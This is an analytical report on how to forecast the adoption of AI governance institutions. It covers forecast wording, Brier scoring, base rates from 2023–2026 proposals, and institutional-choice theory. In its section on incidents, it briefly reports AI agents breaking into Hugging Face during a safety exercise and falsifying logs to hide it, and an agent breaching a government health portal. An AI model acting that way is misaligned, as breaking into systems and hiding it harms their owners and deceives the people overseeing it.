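# Methods for forecasting which AI governance institutions will be adopted

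## What it means to forecast an institution

Forecasting AI governance institutions means predicting which institutions governments and companies will adopt for developing and overseeing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An institution here is a lasting set of rules setting out who may do what, whether or not an organisation runs it. Examples include a national licensing agency, a treaty with inspectors, an established practice of outside audits, and an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Adoption occurs when the actors who must consent to an institution bring it into force.

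Much of the writing on these institutions has a purpose other than forecasting. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, sorts research by whether it clarifies the problem, maps the options or recommends some of them. A forecaster can use the maps of options, but even a good recommendation is not evidence that anyone will follow it.

### Four questions about one proposal

An argument about an institution may concern whether it would be the best one, whether it is feasible, whether governments and companies will adopt it, or whether it would work once adopted. People often confuse these questions. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review of proposals for new international bodies, collects objections to the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI", named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog. Howard opposes central control of frontier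 AI even if states could achieve it, because it would favour the laboratories that are already powerful, which is a claim about what would be best. Drexel and Depp doubt that states could negotiate such intense oversight even if the technical side worked, which is a claim about feasibility. Sepasspour and Law worry that a new agency would not work in time, because the IAEA developed slowly. It opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role in non-proliferation with the treaty of 1968 and gained stronger verification powers only in 1997. A reader could accept all three objections and still not know how likely governments are to create the agency.

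Feasibility and adoption are easy to confuse. An arrangement is feasible if there are terms that every necessary party could accept. Several arrangements can be feasible at once, and most of them will never be adopted. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) distinguishes the two. It tentatively judges such a project both desirable and feasible, but concedes that many of the threats other countries might use to get the United States to join are very unlikely today. It also says that the project is more likely if American leaders come to expect an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration of AI progress), and that they probably will not.

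Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, counts a realistic chance of implementation among the merits of his own proposal. This is sensible when giving advice, but it makes a ranking made this way hard to use as a forecast, because a proposal may rank high for its other merits or for its chance of being implemented.

Whether an institution will be adopted is related to whether it would work, because governments are more willing to adopt something they expect to work. But they act on that expectation, which may be wrong.

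### Choice and emergence

Some institutions come from a deliberate choice, such as a treaty or a statute. For example, European Union lawmakers passed the AI Act, which binds every member state and created an AI Office. Someone forecasting such a law can ask who votes and when.

Other institutions emerge from many separate decisions rather than a single choice. Leading AI companies now typically publish long transparency reports or safety evaluations, which Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, calls "emerging quasi-standards". Each company decides for itself, and the practice can become hard for a new company to ignore even if no legislature acts. An institution that emerges this way may also be chosen later, if a legislature writes the practice into law.

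An institution that emerges gradually has no signing date, so the forecaster has to set a threshold for when it counts as adopted. People could argue for years over whether "safety reports will become standard" has come true. The forecaster can prevent this by predicting that "at least six of the eight largest developers will publish a safety evaluation with every major model they release in 2028", as long as someone lists the eight and defines "major". Any fixed number is better than none, even though the choice is arbitrary.

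### The candidates

Maas and Villalobos cover 49 proposals for new international AI institutions and sort them into seven models by function.

| Model | What such a body does | Existing example | Proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Gives policymakers an agreed account of the facts without telling them what to do | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Commission on Frontier AI |
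| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Brings states closer to a common response, often through non-binding norms | OECD, G7 | International AI Organisation, a forum that would also set standards |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Aligns national rules and sometimes certifies compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization | Certification of each country's AI oversight, with trade barriers against the uncertified |
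| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Stops dangerous production, spread or use through bans, licences or inspection | IAEA safeguards | An authority that inspects AI systems and requires audits |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Watches for shocks and coordinates the reaction | Financial Stability Board | Geotechnology Stability Board |
| International joint research | Pools states' resources in one project, sometimes with a monopoly | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Multilateral AGI Consortium |
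| Distribution of benefits and access | Passes a technology or its proceeds to those who lack it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Frontier AI Collaborative |

These models cover only new bodies. Maas and Villalobos warn that states now tend to extend existing norms or adapt existing organisations rather than create new ones, and that American policy has been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements. A forecaster who treated the table as the full list of options might leave out the most likely ones.

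Within countries, the main candidates are regulators and audit regimes. A domestic regulator is a public body with legal power to set and enforce rules for AI developers. It may run a licensing regime, under which a developer needs permission before training or releasing a model. In an audit regime, outside examiners check a developer's systems or procedures against a standard. Schiff sees private audit firms and start-ups leading the emerging AI audit regime, and compares it to the auditing of organic food, where producers have been able to pick a favourable auditor.

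There remains the matter of who owns and runs frontier development. Bostrom calls this one half of governance, the other half being the rules that governments impose on the sector. The main arrangements are these:

- Regulated private enterprise: companies own and run development within limits that governments set.
- Open global investment, Bostrom's proposal: companies stay in charge, but investors and governments around the world can buy shares, and the host government makes it hard for itself to seize the firm.
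- A "Manhattan Project for AGI": one national government runs the work. It might not need to nationalise anyone. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how the US Defense Production Act might let a president monopolise the necessary computing power, and so in effect ban frontier training elsewhere, though experts contest whether this is practicable.
- A "CERN for AGI": several states jointly operate and control the project.
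- An "Intelsat for AGI": states hold shares and vote roughly in proportion to them, as members of the Intelsat satellite consortium did. MacAskill and Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, prefer this precedent because they expect AGI's main uses to be commercial.
- A UN-led project: the whole membership of the United Nations sponsors the work.

Almost any owner could coexist with almost any regulator. "Which institution will win?" is therefore usually several questions.

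### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast is checkable if people who disagree about it today would agree, when the date arrives, on whether it came true. It needs to name an institution, a date, and a test for adoption that a body existing only on paper would fail. Schiff expects AI governance in the near term to resemble the climate regime, with shared goals, national flexibility and weak enforcement. This prediction is useful and plausible, but two careful readers could disagree about whether it had come true in a given year.

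The forecast "There will be an IAEA for AI by 2030" is ambiguous, because people mean different things by "an IAEA for AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for one at a summit in New Delhi, according to Logos Press' *Sam Altman calls for "IAEA for AI" at global summit*. Brundage notes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that people have different versions in mind, and his own includes access to computing supply chains and the right to inspect data centres. Looking at the IAEA itself doesn't settle the meaning, since Maas and Villalobos cite the agency or its arrangements under four of their seven models, for functions ranging from enforcement to its nuclear fuel bank. Even "safeguards" covers many tools, and Krawec (2026) examines 24 separate verification tools in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*.

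A forecast should also specify its deadline and what must happen by then. "By 2030" leaves the second open, and may or may not include 2030 itself. The IAEA's statute was approved on 23 October 1956 and entered into force on 29 July 1957, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). A prediction of an agency "by the end of 1956" would have been right if approval was enough, but wrong if the statute had to be in force.

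Published questions show how much such details can affect a forecast. On Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' probabilities, *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* (2023) stood at 50% in December 2024, with a deadline at the end of 2029. A Metaculus question on whether the United States and China would both be party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development stood at 16% for 2030 in October 2025. Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* requires only that three G7 countries participate, and stood at 35% in July 2026. *Will a international AI watchdog body enter into force*, a small play-money market on Manifold, stood at 64% in December 2025 for a watchdog by the end of May 2027. Under its rules, neither the United States nor China need join, and the body need not be effective. This question had the highest probability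 of the four, with the earliest deadline and the weakest test, but the crowds were small and the dates differ, so the gaps can't be attributed to wording alone.

Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists "trivial pathways" among the ways a question can fail: the event happens, but in a manner nobody cared about. A version of the IAEA forecast that closes them off might run:

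> Before 1 January 2030, a binding international agreement on AI will be in force with both the United States and China as parties. It will give an international body the right to inspect data centres that train AI models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That body will have completed at least one such inspection in each of the two countries.

This wording identifies the institution by its members and powers instead of a nickname. The inspection clause excludes a body that exists only on paper, but it requires only that the body operate. Whether the institution works, including whether its inspectors would catch a violation, is a separate question.

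Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* advises forecasters to settle sources, edge cases and fall-back criteria in advance. Here the treaty depositary's records can establish membership and entry into force, and the body's own reports can establish the inspections. If it publishes no reports, statements from both governments are enough. An existing organisation with a new mandate counts, but a preparatory commission does not, even if it already runs monitoring equipment, as the one for the nuclear test-ban treaty does. A forecaster who disagrees with that exclusion can ask separately about signature, entry into force and first inspection, which is probably better practice anyway because they may happen years apart.

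### Scoring the forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced for weather forecasts. It is calculated from the squared difference between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened, counted as 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. A lower score means a more accurate forecast.

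Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.8 to a government creating a licensing agency by a certain date, and the government does not create one. The Brier score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. If the forecaster instead assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three rival institutions and governments adopt the second, the score is (0.5 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.25 + 0.49 + 0.04 = 0.78.

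The two figures use different scales. The licensing example counts only the event itself and runs from 0 to 1, a common shortcut for yes-or-no questions. Brier's original formula sums over every outcome and runs from 0 to 2, as in the example with three rivals. Under that formula, the licensing forecast would score 1.28, because the 0.2 on "no agency" was also off by 0.8. Anyone comparing published scores has to check which version was used for each.

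A score also has to be compared with a baseline. Brier gives ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19 on his scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecasts showed skill. The three-institution forecast scored 0.78, which is worse than the 0.67 it would have scored by giving each option one-third.

The rule is useful because it rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p and states q, the expected score on the 0-to-1 version is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p. Overstating or understating confidence therefore worsens the score on average.

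Two difficulties matter particularly for institutions. The first is that Brier's score requires outcomes that are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so a set of three rivals needs a fourth entry for "none of these", and if governments could adopt two of them, the forecaster should score each separately. The second is the small number of cases. If a long run of independent events each have a 70% chance, a forecaster who always says 0.7 and another who always says 0.6 will have average scores that differ by only 0.01, and it takes about 340 events for a gap that size to reach two standard errors. There will not be hundreds of major AI institutions, so methods have to be tested mostly on other subjects.

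### What every method has to supply

A method for predicting adoption needs a list of options, the actors who have a say, an account of what they want, and a rule for getting from those wants to an outcome. Forethought's plan for an Intelsat-style project has all four. The options are an international project, an American government project, regulated private enterprise and a UN-led project. The actors are the United States and a small group of allies, some of them essential to the chip supply chain. The United States would want shared costs, foreign talent and secure chips, while the allies would want not to be shut out. Forethought infers these wants from national interest rather than measuring them.

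The plan's voting rule would apply only after states had formed the project. The United States would then hold 52% of the votes, enough to carry ordinary decisions alone, while major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members. Those votes give nobody the power to create the project. To form it, the allies must first make a coalition and then reach an agreement with Washington.

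The decision rule can change the outcome even when everyone's preferences stay the same. Suppose three governments are considering a licensing agency, an audit regime or nothing new. Government A prefers licensing, then audits, then nothing. B prefers audits, then nothing, then licensing. C prefers nothing, then audits, then licensing. If change requires unanimity, C blocks it. If a majority is enough, A and B adopt audits. If A can act alone, perhaps because the leading companies are on its territory, the outcome is licensing. With emergence there is no vote, so the rule has to describe which companies copy which, and how many must adopt a practice before the rest are worse off staying out.

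## Which AI governance institutions were proposed and which were adopted

The simplest way to forecast whether an institution will be adopted is to list earlier proposals, count how many came into force, and use that share as a first estimate for the next one. The list is the reference class, and the share is its base rate. This method requires no theory of what anyone wants. For frontier AI, the list begins around 2023 and is short, but any more elaborate method has to be consistent with it.

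### The record to December 2026

The dates below show when each proposal took public form.

| Proposal | Date | Adopted by December 2026 | Legal force | Gap between proposal and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "IAEA for AI" | By 2023 | Nothing | None | No inspectors and no treaty |
| "CERN for AI" | By 2023 | Nothing | None | No joint frontier laboratory |
| "IPCC for AI" | By 2023 | UN scientific panel, created August 2025 | UN resolution that binds no state or company | Experts serve as individuals, and governments don't approve the text |
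| Council of Europe convention on AI | Open for signature from 2024 | Not in force in March 2026 | Binding on its parties once in force | Enforcement untested |
| Network of AI safety institutes | 2024 | Running since 2024, under a new name since December 2025 | None | "Safety" has gone from the name |
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | One session held, the next set for 27 November | Political agreement | The channel has no start date or agreed triggers |
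| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2021 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Binding, with fines | Small |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | 2021 | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Binding from those dates | Delays of 16 and 12 months |
| California SB 1047 | 2024 | Nothing: the governor vetoed it | None | Total |
| California SB 53 | 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Binding, with fines | No outside audits |
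| California SB 813 | 2025 | Not law at the end of 2025, later outcome unconfirmed | None in 2025 | No private certifiers in 2025 |
| California AB 1405 | 2025 | Not law at the end of 2025, later outcome unconfirmed | None in 2025 | No register of auditors in 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | 2025 | Signed December 2025, in effect from 1 January 2027 | Binding from that date | Amendments brought it close to SB 53 |
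| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Signature unconfirmed | Binding once in force | No audits before 2028 |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Six companies signed | Voluntary | No means of enforcement |

Of the three famous analogies, only the IPCC one has led to a new institution. The UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts, who report each year on what is known about AI. An international scientific assessment, the International AI Safety Report, already existed by then. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) counts the report, which was written by more than 100 experts and backed by more than 30 countries, among the few durable products of the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023.

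The Council of Europe convention is the first legally binding international treaty on AI, and countries outside the Council can join. Wallsten notes that it had not entered into force by March 2026.

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and work on standards, mostly without power to regulate. They spread as governments copied one another. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) summarises a comparison by Araujo, Fort and Guest, who call them the first institutional model that several governments had adopted in a similar form. Britain and the United States set up theirs in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. By October 2024 seven jurisdictions had some version, counting the EU's AI Office, which has much broader powers. The United States launched a network of institutes at the Seoul summit in 2024.

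In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Wallsten describes as dismantling and repurposing it in under two years. The network of institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A forecast that the network would still exist in 2026 would be scored as correct, but the score for a forecast that "a network of AI safety institutes" would still exist depends on whether the renamed bodies count as safety institutes.

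Among the domestic rows, the EU AI Act has to be counted as two cases because one part took effect on time and another was postponed. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and those with the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An amending law postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

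California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act is similar and puts its oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The act takes effect one day after the period this report covers, so it does not count as adopted under a strict definition.

Legislators keep proposing outside audits but have been slow to bring them into force. SB 1047 would have required audits from 2026, but SB 53 does not require them. SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers, giving certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, but only from 2028.

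The White House accord also includes an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press called it "self-policing". President Trump promised to name someone to oversee the accord. Five days later he put Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor and then his nominee for Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. Clayton can presumably embarrass a company that ignores the accord, but the companies face no legal penalty for breaking it.

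### What came of the exchange due by November

The US–China row is the newest and the hardest to score. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. They held the first session in New York in September, during their eighth round of trade negotiations. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* quotes China's Commerce Ministry as placing the session within the existing trade mechanism, with Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading.

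Days later Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed on a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed the channel and the November date but said only that it "respects" the American wording of the name, according to *US-China AI hotline?* (Mint).

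Almost all of the channel's operating details were still undecided. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek trade-press report, noted that the White House had not announced a start date, which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, proposed that the November session define a "major risk" and decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report. It also said that there had been very little time in September.

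Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each government would also need a domestic system requiring AI companies to report serious incidents before it could share them through the channel. In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent still described the two countries as establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. He also said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release.

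Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they favoured at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he spoke of "joint guardrails", again without details, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported.

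In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent claims a more definite agreement, that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement issued after the talks contains it. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should cooperate to keep AI under human control, which is vaguer and does not mention the military.

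On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the promised exchange as scheduled. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan, gave the date as 27 November and said preparations were again running through the trade mechanism. Whether the session took place is unconfirmed, so the table records only the scheduled date.

Forecasters might now disagree about whether a prediction of "a further US–China exchange on AI by the end of November" came true. The presidents discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen before the deadline, which is an exchange on AI between the two countries but plainly not the one the September announcement meant. UDN also reports that the two sides had agreed to meet in the fourth quarter, so by that account a session in December would still be on time.

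### Three regularities

People who follow AI policy tend to use a few rules of thumb about how institutions are adopted, and the table is good enough for a rough test of some of them.

One possible pattern is that voluntary forms precede binding ones. California's SB 53 fits this pattern well, because leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks when the law made them compulsory. American federal policy went from binding to voluntary. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report on models above a computing threshold. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and twenty months later the White House settled for a voluntary accord. In Europe, the binding rules also came first. The EU AI Act entered into force in 2024, a year before the voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply with it.

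Even where voluntary arrangements came before binding rules, that order doesn't help much with forecasting. Voluntary arrangements are easy to make, so almost any binding rule will turn out to have had a voluntary predecessor. A forecaster needs to know what share of voluntary arrangements later became binding, and the table gives little reason to think it is high. The network of institutes has produced no binding rule in two years. Wallsten adds that companies kept their 2023 White House commitments unevenly, and that their performance differed depending on when they signed. A voluntary rule may also weaken instead of becoming binding, as Anthropic's scaling policy did when the company loosened it in February 2026.

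The second rule of thumb, noted by Maas and Villalobos, is that governments tend to extend existing bodies before creating new ones. It fits these cases better than the first. The US–China dialogue developed within tariff negotiations. The American safety institute was part of an existing standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. California and New York each gave the new work to an existing department, and the convention came from the Council of Europe, which was founded in 1949.

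The UN panel, the British institute and the EU's AI Office are new bodies, and governments created them without first trying and abandoning existing ones. Each sits inside an older organisation, which supplied the legal basis, the staff or at least the building. None of the six international proposals has produced a free-standing organisation with its own treaty. A forecaster could reasonably put most of the probability on a new unit within an existing organisation, and then ask which host is most likely. Triolo suggested the safety institutes as hosts for the incident channel.

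The third is that adoption follows incidents. Events in the summer of 2026 seem to support this. In July, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. VOA mentions the incident channel alongside these two events, and both the channel and an accord were in place by the end of September. KJZZ connects Trump's talk of guardrails with a series of technology outages that had led him to replace the White House cyber director.

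The dates give less support to the idea that a major incident prompts adoption. Of the seven measures (the EU Act, the network, the UN panel, SB 53, the RAISE Act, the dialogue and the accord), governments had agreed the first five before the Hugging Face attack, without any incident of that size to prompt them. The dialogue goes back to the Beijing summit in May. That leaves only the accord, and the incident channel added to talks already planned, as possible responses to the attack. The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties came into force in late July, eleven days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Legislators had prepared the postponement well before, but the attack evidently didn't stop them.

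A fair test of whether incidents lead to adoption would also need to include the incidents that nobody acted on. In a year with an incident most months, everything governments adopt will follow one, whether or not the incident caused it. The record supports at most the claim that an incident may affect the content of an agreement already being developed, which would explain why the September summit produced a channel specifically for incidents.

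### Choosing the reference class

Suppose someone wants a starting probability for a new proposal. Two reference classes suggest themselves: all the proposed international bodies in the table, of which there are six if one counts the convention, and all the frontier-AI bills that reached a final vote. The second contains the EU AI Act, SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. (Illinois's SB 315 is left out because its signature is unconfirmed. Counting it as signed would make four successes out of five, and counting it as a failure three out of five.)

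| Reference class | Strict test | Loose test |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed international bodies | Binding and in force: 0 of 6, or 0% | Operating in any form: 3 of 6, or 50% |
| Bills that reached a final vote | In force by December 2026: 2 of 4, or 50% | Signed into law: 3 of 4, or 75% |

Three international proposals pass the loose test: the UN panel, the network and the dialogue. If the convention entered into force late in 2026, the share passing the strict test becomes one in six, or 17%.

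So the record supports anything from 0% to 75%. If the institution does not appear, a forecast of 75% gets a Brier penalty of 0.56 on the 0-to-1 scale. Six cases are too few to justify a forecast of 0%. A common remedy is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. That turns 0 of 6 into 1 of 8, or 12.5%, which would get a penalty of about 0.02 for the same outcome.

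Neither class is correct in itself, but some choices are clearly bad for a given question. The 75% comes from four bills that all passed their final vote, of which three were signed and one was vetoed. Legislative leaders rarely call a vote they expect to lose, so this class leaves out nearly all the usual ways a bill fails. The 75% is therefore informative about a bill that has just passed but close to useless for one still in committee. Adding SB 813 and AB 1405, which were not law at the end of 2025, lowers the share signed by that date to three of six.

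The same reasoning applies to the strength of the institution. The 50% adoption rate for talks and panels is probably about right for a second scientific panel, but it would be wrong for an inspectorate with a right of entry to data centres, because the relevant past cases there are binding international bodies.

The four cases are also not independent. SB 53 was a successor to SB 1047, and New York amended its Act to resemble SB 53, so those three bills are closer to one long negotiation than to three separate trials. Even if all four were independent, three successes would give a standard 95% interval for the true rate of about 19% to 99%. Using a base rate also means assuming that the next case will resemble the earlier ones, but the political actors change. Republicans did badly in the November 2026 midterms, so the next case will meet a different Congress. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile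 truce* (2026) lists shifting politics in Washington and new American limits on AI chips among the things that could strain relations with China.

### The bias from counting prominent proposals

Everything in the table is there because people have heard of it, which distorts the rates in more than one direction.

Bills usually become well known by coming close to passing. If legislators introduced 100 bills on frontier AI, national newspapers covered only the ten that got furthest, and governors signed six of those ten and none of the rest, someone relying on the newspapers would calculate a success rate of 60%. The true rate for newly introduced bills would be 6%.

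International proposals such as an "IAEA for AI" often become well known because they are ambitious and easy to picture, but ambitious bodies are hard to create. An existing committee that adds AI to its agenda may never make the news. A list of famous international proposals could therefore understate how often governments adopt something modest.

Hindsight is a third source of distortion. The network and the dialogue are among the six international rows largely because they were created, and there would be little record of a similar network that officials discussed in 2024 and dropped. Counting only ideas already in circulation in 2023 leaves the IAEA, CERN and IPCC analogies and the convention, which was then under negotiation. One of those four has succeeded on the loose test, a rate of 25%, which is half the earlier rate.

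The best protection is a list drawn up before the outcomes were known, such as the review by Maas and Villalobos, which covers 49 proposals from 2023. Three successes out of 49 would be 6%, but that calculation mixes two lists. The network and the dialogue came later, and several of the 49 proposals could each be matched to the UN panel. For a proper count, a researcher would merge the duplicates and define success before checking what happened to each proposal. The count would still miss institutions that nobody thought to propose in 2023, quite possibly including an AI safety dialogue run by a treasury secretary during tariff negotiations.

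## Comparative institutional analysis: who would accept which arrangement

A base rate gives every proposal in its class the same probability. To distinguish between proposals, a forecaster has to look at how each would affect the governments and companies that could block it. The usual method is comparative institutional analysis, which compares what each actor would gain and lose under the feasible arrangements to explain or predict which one the actors choose. Economists and political scientists have mostly applied it to existing institutions, so it has little track record as a forecasting method.

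### Theories of institutional choice

Oliver Williamson's *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) uses transaction costs to explain why companies make some things themselves and buy others. These are the costs of reaching and enforcing an agreement, such as lawyers' fees. Buying on the open market works well if either side can easily go elsewhere. But a company that builds a power station next to a coal mine depends on that mine, and the mine's owner can demand better terms once the station is built. Williamson would expect the two to want a long contract or a merger. A country that relied on one foreign AI developer would be in a similar position, and by the same reasoning it should want more than an ordinary customer's contract, perhaps shares, a vote or a treaty.

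Williamson also argued, in *The Mechanisms of Governance* (1996), that an existing arrangement counts as inefficient only if somebody can describe a feasible alternative that would still be better after counting what is lost in switching. For a forecaster, this means that existing arrangements should usually survive, including ones with obvious faults. Bostrom argues similarly when he asks "compared to what?" after conceding that his investment model would give people in poor countries very little influence.

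Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, apply similar reasoning to states. They assume that states design institutions to further their own goals, and they try to explain an institution's membership, the issues it covers, how centralised it is, who controls its decisions and how easily its rules can change. Their conjectures link these features to the problem the states face. Strong incentives to cheat should lead to a smaller membership. States that cannot see what others are doing should centralise more, for instance by having one body collect information. Unequal contributions should lead to unequal votes.

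All of those conditions probably hold for frontier AI, so the conjectures point towards a small club with central inspectors and weighted voting. But another conjecture is that membership widens when states disagree sharply about who gets what, and AGI would surely cause such disagreement. Koremenos and colleagues considered each effect with all else held constant, and they warn that the conjectures need not be consistent. To predict the club's size, a forecaster still has to judge whether this disagreement will outweigh the conditions that favour a small club.

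The theory also concerns the form agreements take once states reach them. Koremenos later tested it in *The Continent of International Law* (2016) on a random sample of 234 treaties. The sample included only concluded treaties, so even a perfect result would not show that the theory could predict whether negotiations succeed.

In *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (2013), Jupille, Mattli and Snidal assume that officials with limited time and information stop at the first option that is good enough instead of surveying them all. Officials first use whatever institution already handles the issue. If the results are unacceptable, they select another existing institution, then try to change one, and create a new one only as a last resort, because each step takes more effort and is riskier than the one before. Koremenos and colleagues give an example of selection, in which the countries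 that produce most patents moved the issue from the World Intellectual Property Organization, the obvious place to deal with it, to the World Trade Organization, which they chose for its better enforcement.

If this account is right, new bodies should be rare and should appear after existing ones have failed. The US–China dialogue fits this pattern, but the UN scientific panel and the British safety institute do not. Perhaps creating a small unit inside a large organisation is so easy that the pattern hardly applies.

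Masahiko Aoki's *Toward a Comparative Institutional Analysis* (2001) and Avner Greif's *Institutions and the Path to the Modern Economy* (2006) treat institutions as equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour that each person sticks to because of what they expect everyone else to do. Greif's best-known case is a group of eleventh-century Jewish merchants around the Mediterranean who traded through agents overseas. An agent who cheated one merchant could expect no work from the others, and on Greif's account (which other historians dispute) this kept agents honest with little help from courts.

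A treaty that nobody expects anyone to obey is not an institution in this sense. Koremenos and colleagues make the related point that an institution whose members have to punish cheats themselves lasts only if punishing is in their interest. Aoki and Greif also explain how institutions emerge, which the rational-design approach does not do because its definition of an institution excludes tacit arrangements. A practice such as publishing safety evaluations can spread once enough companies expect their rivals to do it, and it should persist until those expectations or the payoffs behind them change.

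### The acceptance condition

Under all these theories, an arrangement can come into force only if every actor able to block it expects to get at least as much from it as from refusing (the actor's outside option). If actor *i* expects *u*ᵢ(*x*) from arrangement *x* and *d*ᵢ from refusing, then *u*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *d*ᵢ must hold for every *i* with a veto.

This invented example has two actors, the United States and its allies. The numbers stand for everything each actor cares about, including money, security and control.

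| Outcome | United States | Allies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Joint project | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Regulated companies with allied access | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Joint project, with allies transferring 3 | 8 | 6 | 14 |

The joint project has the largest total payoff, so it is the best arrangement for the group. But the United States would refuse it, because it gets 5 from the project and 6 from refusing. Both sides prefer regulated companies with allied access to no agreement, and without side payments this is the only deal both would accept.

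If the allies can transfer 3 to the United States, the joint project gives 8 and 6, and both sides prefer it to the alternatives. The transfer could be cash, a guaranteed supply of chips, or a promise to buy American AI services. Koremenos and colleagues cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons.

Any transfer from 1 to 6 would meet the acceptance condition, but both sides prefer the joint project to regulated companies only if the transfer is between 2 and 5. Within that range, the United States wants 5 and the allies want 2. The acceptance condition cannot determine which transfer they would agree on, or whether they would agree at all.

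Transaction costs can reverse the result. Suppose that negotiating and running a new international organisation reduces each side's payoff by 2, while regulated companies need no new organisation. After the transfer of 3, the joint project is worth 6 and 4, and the United States again prefers regulated companies. No other transfer could make both sides prefer the project, because its total payoff has fallen to 10, while regulated companies yield 11.

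The allies also have to believe that they will get their 9. They would pay at the start and collect their share of the benefits years later, when the United States might be able to take over the data centres and keep nearly everything. If the allies expect this, the project may be worth only 2 to them, and they will refuse to join. Safeguards against an American takeover would raise the project's value to the allies but presumably lower it for the Americans.

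The result depends most on the outside options, which are also the hardest numbers to know. If American leaders thought going it alone was worth 12, the two outside options would total 15. The joint project produces only 14, so no transfer could satisfy both sides.

### Who would own an AGI project

Several published comparisons of ownership models can be read as applications of this method. They mostly assess which model is best, but they also claim that some models are more acceptable than others. The table lists whose agreement each model needs and any evidence that they would give it.

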